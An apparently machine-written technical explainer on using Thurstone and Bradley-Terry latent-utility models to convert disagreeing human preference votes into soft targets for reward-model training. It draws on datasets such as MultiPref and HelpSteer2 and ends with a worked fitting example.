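# Latent-utility models for turning disagreeing preference labels into soft training targets

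## Preference labels, latent utilities and soft targets

Developers train language models partly on people's comparisons of the models' answers. A rater reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and marks the better one. Many thousands of these marks make up a preference dataset, and training on it makes the language model more likely to write the kind of answers that raters chose. This practice is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Raters often disagree about the same pair, but common training recipes cannot represent the disagreement because they need one winner per pair. A latent-utility model assumes that each rater attaches an unobserved value, a latent utility, to each response at the moment of judging. The analyst fits this model to all the votes together and uses it to compute the probability that a rater would prefer A. That probability can then replace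 the single winner as the training label.

### From votes to a training loss

In the standard recipe, the labels first train a reward model, a network that takes a prompt and a response and returns one number. Nathan Lambert writes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that engineers usually build one by attaching a small linear layer to a language model, which turns the model's final internal state into a score. They score both responses in a pair and pass the difference through the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), to get the reward model's probability that the first response is preferred. This probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training lowers −log σ(chosen score − rejected score), averaged over the dataset. In a later stage, the language model that generates responses, called the policy, learns to write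 ones that score highly.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy directly on the labels, without the separate network. It keeps the logistic formula but scores each response by the logarithm of the ratio of its probability under the policy to its probability under a frozen reference copy, multiplied by a constant.

Some raters do more than pick a winner: they score each response from 1 to 5, or mark on a graded scale how much better one response is. Lambert's *Lecture 8* reports that in practice almost everyone trains on comparisons reduced to "chosen" and "rejected" and keeps the ratings separately. This reduction treats a pair rated 5 and 2 the same as a pair rated 4 and 3.

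A majority label hides how much the raters disagreed. If five raters compare A with B, the label is A whether all five choose A or only three do, and the training data no longer show the difference. The log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the label, keeps falling as that probability approaches 1. In both cases, training therefore keeps pushing the scores of A and B further apart, with no finite gap at which the loss is lowest.

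A soft target is a probability between 0 and 1 that serves as the label in place of a single winner. For a soft target t and a model probability q, the log loss becomes

−t log q − (1 − t) log(1 − q),

and it is lowest where q equals t. Take the 3-to-2 pair with t = 0.6. A model that gives A a probability of 0.6 has a loss of 0.67, and one that gives A a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 1.85. Under the majority label the same two models have losses of 0.51 and 0.01, so the overconfident one looks far better. With the soft target the best gap between the two scores is finite: log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

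Binary labels lose information about how the raters split only when they are reduced to a majority vote. If a developer keeps the five votes as separate rows, three for A and two for B, the losses on those rows add up to exactly five times the soft-target loss at t = 0.6. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) use the soft-target form directly in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*. Their target is the pooled win probability, which is the average over raters of each rater's probability of preferring A.

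The vote share, the observed fraction of raters who preferred response A, is a usable soft target, but it is coarse. Five votes allow only six possible shares, and a single vote allows only 0 or 1. A developer would like to have the underlying probability that a rater prefers A. Other comparisons involving the same responses carry information about that probability, but using that information requires a model that connects one pair with another.

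### Utility as a mean plus noise

A random-utility model gives every response a mean utility, say a for A and b for B. For each judgment, the model adds random noise ε₁ to a and ε₂ to b, and the rater picks the response with the higher total. The rater therefore picks A when a + ε₁ > b + ε₂, or equivalently when ε₂ − ε₁ < a − b. The probability that the rater prefers A is thus the probability that the difference between the noise terms is less than the difference in mean utility. Getting a formula for this probability requires choosing a probability distribution for the noise.

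The psychologist Louis Thurstone chose the normal distribution. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to place handwriting specimens, lifted weights or children's drawings on a scale, using nothing but judgments of which of two was better or heavier. Let both noise terms be normal and independent, with the same standard deviation s. Their difference is then normal too, with variance 2s², and so

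P(A over B) = Φ((a − b) / (s√2)),

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. Models with normally distributed utilities go by the name Thurstonian, or probit. This one is the simplest of Thurstone's five cases, Case V. His full law gives each item its own spread and lets the noise on the two items correlate. Thurstone thought Case V suitable for "rather coarse scaling" and warned against assuming equal spreads without an experimental test.

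The Bradley-Terry model follows from Gumbel noise, a lopsided bell curve with its longer tail on the right. For a Gumbel variable, the probability of falling below x is exp(−e⁻ˣ). The derivation takes three steps. Fix A's latent utility at some value u; B's then falls below it with probability exp(−exp(b − u)). Multiply by the density of A's utility at u, which is exp(a − u) · exp(−exp(a − u)). Then integrate over all u. With the substitution t = e⁻ᵘ the integral becomes that of a plain exponential, eᵃ · exp(−t(eᵃ + eᵇ)), for t from zero to infinity, and the answer is

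P(A over B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ) = σ(a − b).

Ordinary reward models use this formula, so anyone who trains one is already using a random-utility model. If all raters share the same mean utilities, the reward model's scores estimate those utilities up to a constant. Gumbel noise is attractive largely because it is convenient. Train (2012), in *Logit*, a textbook chapter on the many-option version of the formula, attributes its popularity to a closed form that is easy to interpret. He adds that the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce originally derived the formula in 1959 from assumptions about the choice probabilities themselves.

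A utility gap of 1 shows how the two formulas compare. With s = 1, Thurstone's gives Φ(0.707) = 0.76, and Bradley-Terry gives σ(1) = 0.73. The disagreement says little about raters, though, because standard Gumbel noise has a standard deviation of about 1.28, so the two gaps of 1 are in different units. Utilities have no natural unit, and a fairer comparison begins with votes. Suppose that 80% of raters prefer A to B. Thurstone's formula turns this into a gap of 1.19, and Bradley-Terry into log 4, or 1.39. Suppose further that 80% prefer B to a third response C, and that nobody has compared A with C. Both models add the two gaps and turn the sum back into a probability:

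| Share preferring A to B, and B to C | Predicted share for A over C, Thurstone | Predicted share for A over C, Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 95.4% | 94.1% |
| 95% | 99.95% | 99.72% |

In the upper row, the choice of noise distribution makes little difference. In the lower row, Thurstone's formula predicts about 5 dissenting votes in 10,000 and Bradley-Terry predicts about 28, so log loss penalizes Thurstone's formula more when a dissenting vote occurs.

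The table also shows that a latent-utility model, unlike the vote share alone, can supply a target for a pair that no rater has seen. To do so, it assumes that utility gaps add up along a line. Votes that run in a cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A, contradict this assumption. Whether the model could account for such votes by allowing correlated noise is a separate question.

### What the noise may stand for

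Both derivations leave the source of the noise unspecified. Lambert's lecture lists "noise or signal" among the open questions about rater disagreement, and the meaning of a target of 0.6 depends on the answer.

Labels may disagree because each rater wavers between responses A and B. Thurstone's basic law concerns a single observer who compares the same two items many times and does not always give the same answer. On this reading, a target of 0.6 means that every rater finds the two responses about equally good and would choose one only slightly more often than the other, so a small score gap describes the pair accurately.

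If sixty of a hundred raters would always choose A and the other forty would always choose B, the probability that a randomly drawn rater chooses A is still 0.6, even though no rater wavers. Thurstone extended his law to groups in which each person judges a pair once. For one observer, he could define the scale so that the fluctuations were normal, but he acknowledged that for a group normality is an assumption. He considered it safe only if the judges do not split into camps that favour or dislike particular features of the item. He was less certain of it for English compositions than for weights, and chatbot answers are much more like compositions.

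Economists usually start from a population. Daniel McFadden, who developed the standard economic models of discrete choice, recalls in Access Magazine how a distribution of tastes in a population leads to choice probabilities. *Moderate Utility* (He and Natenzon, 2023) points out that the same symbol represents the proportion of consumers who prefer an option in the econometrics of demand and the chance that one individual selects it in psychology.

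The noise can also come from information missing from the analyst's data. *Static Discrete Choice Models*, a chapter on econometric method, defines the error term as something that the individual observes but the econometrician does not. Suppose raters judge two answers to the question "How do I reset it?" after reading the preceding conversation, but the dataset keeps only the question. If A is right for the device in 60% of those conversations and B in the rest, the votes will split 60 to 40 even though all raters who saw the same conversation agree. A target of 0.6 is then a forecast made without part of the prompt, and restoring the missing turns would help more than any refinement of the target.

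Actual votes probably mix all of these. *Dissecting the random component of utility*, a review of research on choice, treats differences between people as only one component of the unobserved variability. It also reports considerable evidence that the variance of the random part of utility is unlikely to be constant, either across people or within one person.

With normal noise the mixture leaves the formula intact. Let each rater waver as before, with standard deviation s on each response, and let the raters' own utility gaps vary normally around a − b with variance v. The probability for a randomly drawn rater is then

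Φ((a − b) / √(2s² + v)),

the same curve with more noise in the denominator. Pooled votes on the pair depend only on this one ratio, so they cannot tell an analyst how much of the noise is wavering and how much is difference of taste.

Under Bradley-Terry the merger is only approximate, because an average of logistic curves is not in general a logistic curve. If two raters have utility gaps of 3 and −1, they prefer A with probabilities 0.95 and 0.27, and the pooled probability is 0.61. Putting their mean gap of 1 into the formula gives 0.73. A reward model that fits the pooled probability exactly needs a score gap of 0.45, less than half of the mean gap. Its scores reproduce the votes but not the raters' average utilities, so a developer who reads them as average benefit will underestimate A's average advantage.

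Repeated judgments can separate some of these cases. If every rater has a 60% chance of choosing the first response on each vote, two votes by the same rater on the same pair agree 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If 60% of raters always choose the first response and 40% always choose the second, two votes by the same rater always agree. Votes by different raters agree 52% of the time in both situations, so a dataset with only one vote per rater on each pair cannot distinguish them. A developer who mistakes firm division for wavering will treat the two responses as nearly interchangeable, even though 40% of people would reliably reject the first and 60% would reliably reject the second.

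The analyst first checks how many votes each pair has, who cast them, and whether anyone judged the same pair twice. Fitting a model to these votes gives the mean utilities and the preference probabilities they imply. The analyst can then consider a richer model, with graded ratings, a separate variance for each response, or covariances between responses, but only as far as the data can support the extra parameters. The fitted probabilities then replace the majority labels in the log loss. Finally, the analyst tests the trained model on votes not used for fitting or training.

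## Reading the votes before fitting a model

To measure how far raters disagreed, an analyst needs their individual votes, which public preference datasets rarely included before 2024. Some had only one vote per pair, and others published only a combined label. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues worked with the creators of the MultiPref and HelpSteer2 datasets to release the individual votes, and then studied the pairs on which raters disagreed.

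### What raters disagree about

MultiPref has about 10,000 response pairs. Four raters compared each pair, and each rater either called a tie or marked one response as slightly or significantly better. In HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each response separately for helpfulness on a five-point scale. Zhang and colleagues turned these scores into preferences by subtraction, counting a difference of one point as slight and a larger one as significant. They called a pair diverging if raters preferred different responses and at least one preference was significant. This was true of 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of roughly 12,000 HelpSteer2 pairs.

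To find out why, the researchers read 100 diverging pairs from each dataset and listed ten causes in four classes. Three of them then applied the list to 50 new pairs from each dataset. Their agreement was moderate, with a Cohen's κ of just under 0.6 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement).

| Class | Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | Responses follow different valid readings of the prompt | 20% | 22% |
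| Response style | Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Limits of the model's abilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | One response complies, the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
| Refusals | Both refuse, in different ways | 20% | 0% |
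| Errors | Mistakes, invented facts or broken output | 14% | 24% |

Disagreement over a pair can have several causes, so each column adds up to about 160%. One MultiPref user asked whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, and the two responses were 356 and 53 words long. In HelpSteer2, one user told the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. One response described the server's strengths, and the other showed a command prompt for the user's input.

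Zhang and colleagues conclude that factors such as length, technical level or how annotators read an underspecified prompt influenced more than 75% of disagreements. If so, most dissenting votes carry information about what people want. The individual percentages are rough, since a figure of 20% from 50 pairs has a standard error of nearly 6 points. Reading the pairs also can't always separate carelessness from preference, because when two responses differ in length, a careless vote can look exactly like a disagreement about length.

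The researchers next tested how ordinary reward models score divided pairs. They trained Bradley-Terry models, built on Meta's Llama-3-8B-Instruct, once on majority labels and once on every vote as a separate row. On about 500 held-out pairs per dataset, they recorded the probability that each model gave to the response it scored higher. For MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels averaged 0.79 on pairs where no rater opposed the majority's choice and 0.80 on diverging pairs. Training on every vote lowered these averages to 0.67 and 0.66. On pairs where raters on both sides had significant preferences, the two models averaged slightly more, at 0.82 and 0.69 respectively. For HelpSteer2, the averages were slightly lower on diverging pairs, as they should be. They fell from 0.75 on agreed pairs to 0.72 on diverging ones with majority labels, and from 0.72 to 0.68 with every vote.

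Keeping every vote in effect gave the second model soft targets, which made it less confident about everything but hardly taught it which new pairs would divide people. Zhang and colleagues confirmed this by using a small score gap to detect diverging pairs. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that the detector ranks a random diverging pair above a random pair that does not diverge; guessing gives 0.5. The Bradley-Terry models scored between 0.44 and 0.49. Models that also predicted a variance for each response reached 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2, so the text of a pair contains some information about whether raters will split. Soft targets can correct a reward model's general overconfidence, but the model still has to learn to use that information.

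### Where the votes come from

HelpSteer2 has a larger successor, HelpSteer3, which also uses human raters. Another collection, PersonalLLM, replaces them with simulated users.

| Dataset | Size | Who votes | Votes per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | About 10,000 pairs | 189 people recruited through Prolific | 4 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs after filtering | About 1,000 people in the United States | 3 to 5, 3.41 on average |
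| HelpSteer3 | 40,476 pairs after filtering | Over 6,400 people from 77 countries and regions | 3 to 5 |
| PersonalLLM | 10,402 prompts, 8 responses each | Simulated users built from ten reward models | As many as the analyst simulates |

Filtering the ratings can change the vote share. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, began with three raters per pair, recruited two more when the first three differed widely on helpfulness, and kept only the three ratings that agreed most. Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, asked for a preference between −3 and +3, with no neutral option, and again kept the closest three. Suppose five raters answer −2, −2, −1, +1 and +2, where negative numbers favour the first response. The first response's vote share is 60% before filtering and 100% after, because the closest three answers are −2, −2 and −1.

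The HelpSteer3 team also dropped pairs on which the three remaining answers still differed by more than two points, because it judged that the task was "overly subjective" or that raters had missed something important. NVIDIA's release includes up to three individual preferences per pair. These votes overstate agreement among the original raters, and no model fitted to them can recover the disagreement that was filtered out. For HelpSteer2, the analyst can go back to the unfiltered ratings that Zhang and colleagues used.

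In *PersonalLLM*, Zollo, Siah and colleagues (2024) had eight language models respond to each prompt and ten reward models score every response. Each simulated user is a set of ten weights, and the user's utility for a response is the weighted sum of its ten scores. The weights come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions that add up to 1. Its parameter α controls how even the weights are. In populations of 1,000 such users, the most popular response won a majority on only about half of the prompts.

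A simulated user is always consistent because the weighted sum is fixed, so all the disagreement is between users. The analyst also knows every true utility and can check whether a fitting method recovers it, which is impossible with human votes. However, Zollo and colleagues do not claim that their users closely resemble people, and many simulated votes can represent only a few distinct opinions. *PAFO* (2026), a paper on personalised reward models, simulates 100 users by the same recipe with α set to 0.001. At that value, nearly every user has the same preferences as one of the ten reward models, so 100 votes represent about ten opinions.

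An AI judge is another cheap substitute for human votes, but its verdict on two responses is a poor guide to whether people would disagree about them. When Zhang and colleagues gave a language model a widely used judging prompt that allowed ties, the model picked a winner in 74% of the MultiPref pairs where annotators diverged and 73% of those where they agreed. On HelpSteer2, the figures were 57% and 65%. They also searched WildBench, a benchmark that an AI judge scores, for the prompts most likely to divide people. On 21 of the top 50, some models complied and others refused, and the judge preferred the complying response every time.

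### How far a few votes can be trusted

Even unfiltered votes give only a rough estimate of the probability that a rater prefers A. Suppose that probability is 0.7. Three independent raters will all choose A 34% of the time (0.7³), giving A a vote share of 1. The majority will choose B 22% of the time.

With n votes and a true probability p, the standard error of the vote share is √(p(1 − p)/n). For p = 0.6 and five votes, it is 0.22, so shares of 0.4 and 0.8 would both be unsurprising. The majority picks the less popular response in 32% of such pairs. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take 96 votes.

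Sampling also complicates comparisons between datasets. If p were 0.8 for every pair and nobody called a tie, three raters would split on 48% of pairs and four raters on 59%. MultiPref has four votes per pair and HelpSteer2 mostly has three, so the number of votes may account for part of the gap between MultiPref's divergence rate of 39% and HelpSteer2's 24%.

A raw vote share of 1 also has the drawback of a majority label: no finite score gap is best. A simple remedy is to shrink the share towards 0.5. Before looking at the votes, treat every value of p as equally likely, which is the uniform or Beta(1, 1) distribution. If k of n raters choose A, the probability of those votes is proportional to pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. Multiplying this by the flat prior and rescaling gives a Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1) distribution for p, with mean

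(k + 1) / (n + 2).

This is the same as adding one imaginary vote for each response. A 3-to-0 result becomes 4/5, or 0.80, a 2-to-1 result becomes 3/5, or 0.60, and a 3-to-2 result becomes 4/7, or about 0.57. The best-fitting score gap for the 3-to-0 pair is now finite, at log 4, or about 1.39.

Shrinkage makes the target more accurate for close pairs but less accurate for lopsided ones. With five votes and a true probability of 0.6, it reduces the target's root-mean-square error from 0.22 to 0.16. At a true probability of 0.95, it raises the error from 0.10 to 0.15, because the imaginary votes pull the target too far towards 0.5.

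An analyst can use the votes to check whether the uniform prior suits a dataset. Under that prior, all four possible results for a pair with three votes (0, 1, 2 or 3 for A) are equally likely, so half of these pairs should be unanimous. If far more than half are, the analyst can add m imaginary votes to each side, with m below 1, which makes the target (k + m)/(n + 2m). With m = 0.5, a 3-to-0 result becomes 0.875. If too few are unanimous, m should be above 1. The check fails if dissenting votes were removed before the dataset was released.

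Shrinkage is enough when the analyst needs targets only for pairs that several raters have judged and has no reason to trust some raters more than others. For some datasets, the win counts allow little more than shrinkage. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 have two responses per prompt, so each response appears in only one pair, and a latent-utility model with a separate mean for each response would only reproduce the votes on that pair. PersonalLLM has eight responses per prompt, which make 28 possible pairs, and the votes on one pair help to predict the votes on another.

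With one vote per pair, shrinkage gives every winner a target of 2/3. This reduces overconfidence but doesn't distinguish close pairs from clear ones.

### Items, raters and occasions

The standard error treats raters as interchangeable, though some are more careful than others and some have firm tastes. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, separate these influences with methods from psychology and survey research. They start with tasks that have a correct label. Rater i's tendency to label item j correctly on occasion t is

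Y*ᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + σᵢⱼₜ.

Here μⱼ is the item's true value and βⱼ is its difficulty. The term ρᵢ is the rater's lasting tendency, reflecting traits such as expertise and carefulness, while σᵢⱼₜ covers passing influences such as tiredness. A logistic or normal curve turns the sum into a probability. For subjective tasks, Chew and colleagues replace μⱼ with μⱼ + δᵢⱼ, where δᵢⱼ is the rater's stable view of the item.

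Concepts from testing need some adapting for preference votes, which have no answer key and depend on the difference between two utilities. A rater who scores everything harshly lowers both utilities equally, which leaves the vote the same. A preference for long answers, or a habit of picking whichever response comes first, changes the vote. Difficulty corresponds roughly to how close the two responses are. The temporary part of a rater's preference is harder to identify, since a rater may form a preference only while doing the task.

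Chew and colleagues tried the decomposition on VariErr NLI, a set of 500 items. Four raters judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and wrote down their reasons. Two months later the same raters reviewed the pooled labels and reasons, including their own, without knowing who had written them.

Whether error varied more between items or between raters depended on the definition of error. When error meant departing from the consensus label, items varied most, with a standard deviation of 0.74 on the log-odds scale, compared with 0.30 for raters and 0.22 for labelling rounds. When error meant that raters later rejected their own label, the standard deviation fell to 0.05 for items and rose to 1.19 for raters. An analyst who scores votes against the majority will therefore tend to attribute disagreement to hard items, even when raters regard their votes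 as consistent views of their own.

The same pattern held for ambiguous items. Raters had about nine times the odds of departing from the consensus on them, but were less likely to reject their own labels. The ninefold figure should be given somewhat less weight, because the researchers derived their measure of ambiguity from the annotations.

Another model estimated whether one rater would accept another's label. Some pairs of raters accepted each other's reasoning more often than the items and each person's strictness could explain. Chew and colleagues take this as evidence of lasting differences in interpretation, but they grant that the raters may share a shortcut or have had the same training. Four people are also too few to show how much raters vary in general.

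Their practical advice depends on which component is largest. If differences between items dominate, the developer should spend money on clearer items and instructions, and a consensus label is defensible. If differences between raters dominate, the developer should keep the distribution of votes and collect more information about each rater. To tell which dominates, the developer needs raters who judge many of the same items and judge some of them more than once. HelpSteer2 is poorly suited to this because its roughly 1,000 raters seldom judged the same items.

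### Removing careless votes

The HelpSteer2 team and their contractor removed about half of all annotations. The team argued that noisy ratings can confuse a model about what deserves a high score. The contractor removed ratings by people who consistently disagreed with others, and the team later discarded pairs on which the remaining helpfulness ratings differed by more than two points. Agreement on helpfulness rose from a κ of 0.47 to 0.79. A reward model trained on the remaining data scored 92.0% on RewardBench, a test of picking the better response. This was the highest score at the time.

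We can't conclude from either number that removal helped. Discarding dissenting votes raises κ whether those votes were careless or sincere, and the team also clarified its guidelines along the way, which may have raised κ too. Wang and colleagues also didn't report a matching reward model trained on the unfiltered ratings. Zhang and colleagues made a comparison that is closer to a test of removal, although they merged dissenting votes into a majority label instead of screening out careless raters. Models trained on majority labels predicted individual votes on held-out pairs slightly better than models trained on every vote (66.3% vs. 64.8% on MultiPref and 68.3% vs. 67.8% on HelpSteer2). Each test set had only about 500 pairs, so these small differences are weak evidence that majority labels work better.

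Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Consensus*, argue for keeping disagreement. They asked 20 Malaysian participants to mark AI responses as acceptable or not, with three responses and three participants per prompt. On 85 of 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more participants, which a single-winner label would hide. The paper gives the example of Malaysia's independence, which people can date to 1957 or 1963 depending on whether they mean the Federation of Malaya or the larger state that succeeded it.

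The 79% is weaker evidence than it seems. Participants approved 65% of all responses, and if each approval were an independent draw at that rate, about 80% of prompts would show the same pattern. The figure shows that people often accept more than one response, though a person who accepts two may still prefer one of them. It cannot show that the disagreements follow cultural or regional lines. The participants' written reasons are better evidence for that, because some of them defend a losing response on local or practical grounds.

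Coyne (2026) argues in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that the right treatment of dissent depends on the role developers give raters. If raters stand in for designers who have no time to judge every pair, the designers can overrule them, and a majority label is often the right target. A majority label is also defensible when raters supply evidence about a fact, since many fairly accurate independent judges are more reliable together than alone. When raters supply evidence about a community's opinions, a percentage is more suitable because the developer wants to measure the split itself. Raters may also have authority as a representative sample of the public. In that case, Coyne considers agreement scores out of place and thinks the choice between majority rule and a percentage needs a moral argument.

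A developer who uses soft targets to represent how opinion divides therefore has one less reason to delete dissenting votes. A moderate share of careless votes distorts the targets only to a limited extent. If 10% of votes are coin flips, a share of 0.9 among attentive raters becomes 0.86, and a share of 0.6 becomes 0.59. Removing two sincere dissenters from a 3-to-2 vote distorts the target more, moving it from 0.57 to 0.80 even after shrinkage. It is safer to exclude raters for failed attention checks or implausibly fast answers than for disagreeing. If a dataset doesn't record these, a fitted model can give less weight to raters who seem unreliable across many pairs, though it has to infer their reliability from the votes alone.

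## Fitting latent utilities to paired votes

To fit a latent-utility model, an analyst looks for the mean utilities under which the observed votes were most probable. This is the method of maximum likelihood. Suppose a prompt has several responses with mean utilities μ₁, μ₂ and so on, and wᵢⱼ votes favoured response i over response j. If the votes are independent, the logarithm of their joint probability is, apart from a constant,

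ℓ(μ) = Σ wᵢⱼ log F(μᵢ − μⱼ),

with one term for each ordered pair of responses. F is the curve that turns a utility gap into a preference probability: Φ in Thurstone's model and σ in Bradley-Terry.

### Fixing the zero and the unit

Because only gaps between utilities matter, the analyst has to choose a zero and a unit for the scale. *Parameter Estimation for Thurstone Choice Models* (Vojnović and Yun, 2017) fixes the zero by making the utilities add up to 0. *How to Analyze Paired Comparison Data* (Tsukida and Gupta, 2011) fixes the unit by giving the noise on each response a variance of ½. The difference between two noise terms then has a variance of 1, so Thurstone's formula simplifies to Φ(μᵢ − μⱼ).

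Some analysts rescale the utilities after fitting to make them easier to read. Men, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *Technical Report on Visual Quality Assessment for Frame Interpolation*, had crowd workers compare video frames generated by 141 algorithms. In each of eight scenes, they randomly paired every frame with six others, which gave 423 of the 9,870 possible pairs, and collected 30 votes per pair. They also added two imaginary frames, one worse than all the others and one as good as the true frame, and rescaled the fitted utilities so that these two scored 0 and 1. This makes scenes comparable, but a gap on the new scale no longer gives the right probability when put into Φ, so an analyst who wants soft targets should compute them before rescaling.

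With more than two responses, maximum likelihood has no closed-form solution. But the log-likelihood is concave for both models, so a computer can maximize it in small steps without getting stuck at a local maximum below the global one. For Bradley-Terry, the slope with respect to μᵢ is the number of votes response i won minus the expected number under the model. Each step therefore raises the utilities of responses that won more votes than expected, and at the best fit the expected and actual totals are equal for every response. *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons* (2022) gives an iteration that reaches the same solution as Ernst Zermelo's classic algorithm and was faster on every dataset tested.

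### Infinite estimates and the prior that prevents them

The comparisons form a graph, with a dot for each response and a line between any two that somebody compared. If the graph falls into separate pieces, the votes determine the utility gaps within each piece but not between pieces. Suppose raters compared A only with B, and C only with D. Raising the utilities of A and B by the same amount doesn't change the probability of any vote, so the gap between A and C could be anything.

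A connected graph doesn't guarantee finite estimates, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. If A won all its votes, no finite utility for A maximizes the likelihood, and the fitted probability that A wins is 1. Butler and Whelan's *The existence of maximum likelihood estimates in the Bradley-Terry model* uses graph theory to analyse such datasets.

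Lester Ford found the exact condition for Bradley-Terry in 1957. For every way of splitting the responses into two groups, each group must contain a response that beat one from the other group at least once. *Asymptotic comparison of identifying constraints for Bradley-Terry models* (2022) restates this with arrows from winners to losers, where every response must be reachable from every other by following the arrows.

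Maximum likelihood gives finite utilities only when Ford's condition holds, though Tsukida and Gupta recommend it partly because, in their view, it avoids infinite values. If A beats B by 10 to 0 but B sometimes beats C and C sometimes beats A, the other votes keep the gap between A and B finite. If nothing ever beats A, the gap is infinite. A prompt with only two responses fails the condition whenever its raters all agree.

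A prior keeps the fitted utilities finite. Tsukida and Gupta suggest treating each utility as a draw from a standard normal distribution, which subtracts Σμᵢ²/2 from the log-likelihood. This penalty grows without limit as the utilities move away from 0, while the log-likelihood cannot exceed 0, so the best utilities are always finite. For a single pair of responses, this prior turns a 3-to-0 vote into a target of 0.89 and a single vote into 0.78. Shrinkage with one imaginary vote per response gave 0.80 and 0.67, so the choice of prior matters a good deal when there are few votes.

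*Tractable Ridge Regression for Paired Comparisons* (Varin and Firth, 2024) estimates the strength of such a penalty from the data without refitting the model. In their simulations, the penalised fit predicted much better than plain maximum likelihood. *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2019) uses an imaginary response with a utility of 0 that beats each real response once and loses to each once. Even if these votes have a small weight, every response can be reached from every other through a chain of wins, so the data satisfy Ford's condition.

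The accuracy of the finite estimates depends on the shape of the graph. Vojnović and Yun show that the comparison design affects the mean squared error through the graph's algebraic connectivity, which is zero for a disconnected graph and grows as more links join its parts. For example, an analyst with 280 votes to distribute among eight responses could put 10 on each of the 28 pairs or 40 on each of the seven links of a chain. If the error variance of a directly measured gap is inversely proportional to its number of votes, both designs estimate the gap between neighbours in the chain equally accurately, but the error variance of the gap between the two ends is seven times as large with the chain.

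Joining the ends into a ring, with 35 votes per link, considerably reduces the variance of the worst gap, to about 2.3 times that of the full design. *Thurstone Model*, from the search company ZeroEntropy, uses rings like this to keep its comparison graphs connected while comparing few pairs.

### Thurstone's Cases III and V

Thurstone's full law gives the probability of preferring A to B as

Φ((a − b) / √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)),

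where σ_A and σ_B are the standard deviations of the two latent utilities and ρ is their correlation. Case III sets every correlation to zero but keeps a separate standard deviation for each response. Case V also makes the standard deviations equal. The names are not always used consistently: Men and colleagues describe their model as Case V but write it with separate variances, which is Case III.

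Mosteller (1951), in *Remarks on the Method of Paired Comparisons*, showed that Case V holds under weaker assumptions than Thurstone's. If all the standard deviations equal σ and all the correlations equal ρ, the denominator is σ√(2(1 − ρ)) for every pair, and the choice of unit absorbs this constant. Votes that fit Case V therefore provide no evidence about whether the utilities share a common correlation.

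Case III requires more data than Case V. With n responses there are n(n − 1)/2 vote shares. After fixing the zero and the unit, Case V has n − 1 parameters to estimate and Case III has 2n − 2. Three responses give three shares, which is enough for the two parameters of Case V but not for the four of Case III. With four responses, Case III has as many parameters as shares, so no shares are left to check the model. Estimating a variance for each response therefore requires data from other prompts or from ratings.

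### A worked example

Suppose ten raters compare each pair among three responses, A, B and C. A beats B in 7 votes, B beats C in 8, and A beats C in 8. Mosteller showed that the usual procedure for Case V is a least-squares fit, which an analyst can do by hand for a small dataset.

First, convert each vote share into a normal score, the utility gap that would produce that share. The inverse of Φ gives 0.524 for a share of 0.7 and 0.842 for a share of 0.8. Next, average each response's scores against all three responses, counting 0 for the comparison with itself:

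- A: (0 + 0.524 + 0.842)/3 = 0.46
- B: (−0.524 + 0 + 0.842)/3 = 0.11
- C: (−0.842 − 0.842 + 0)/3 = −0.56

The fitted utilities minimise the squared differences between their pairwise gaps and the normal scores. Applying Φ to each gap gives the soft target for that pair.

| Pair | Raw share | Normal score | Fitted gap | Fitted target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.70 | 0.524 | 0.35 | 0.64 |
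| B over C | 0.80 | 0.842 | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| A over C | 0.80 | 0.842 | 1.02 | 0.85 |

On a single scale, the gap between A and C should equal the sum of the other two gaps. The normal scores for those two gaps, 0.524 and 0.842, add up to 1.366, but the score for A over C is only 0.842, which is 0.524 less. Least squares divides this discrepancy equally, lowering each of the two gaps by 0.175 and raising the gap between A and C by the same amount.

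The fitted gap between A and B is two-thirds of the direct score plus one-third of an indirect score, which comes from comparing each of them with C. Both beat C in 8 votes out of 10, so the indirect score is zero and the target falls from 0.70 to 0.64. If the three direct scores are about equally precise, the votes involving C reduce the error variance of this gap by a third, as much as five extra votes on A and B would. With n responses and equal votes on every pair, the variance falls to 2/n of what the direct votes alone would give. There is therefore no gain with two responses, while with eight, ten votes on each pair estimate a gap as precisely as forty direct votes alone.

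This gain depends on the assumption that the gaps add up. The ten-vote example doesn't contradict it, since a discrepancy at least this large would occur about half the time even if it were true. If the same shares had come from 1,000 votes per pair, the evidence against the assumption would be overwhelming. The raw shares would have standard errors of about 0.014, so moving them by 0.05 or more would make the targets worse.

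Maximum likelihood gives nearly the same targets. Under Thurstone's model they match the table to two decimals, and under Bradley-Terry they are 0.65, 0.75 and 0.85. The Bradley-Terry fit depends only on each response's total wins, which are 15 for A, 11 for B and 4 for C. Votes of 5 to 5 between A and B, 10 to 0 for A over C and 6 to 4 for B over C would produce the same totals and therefore the same targets.

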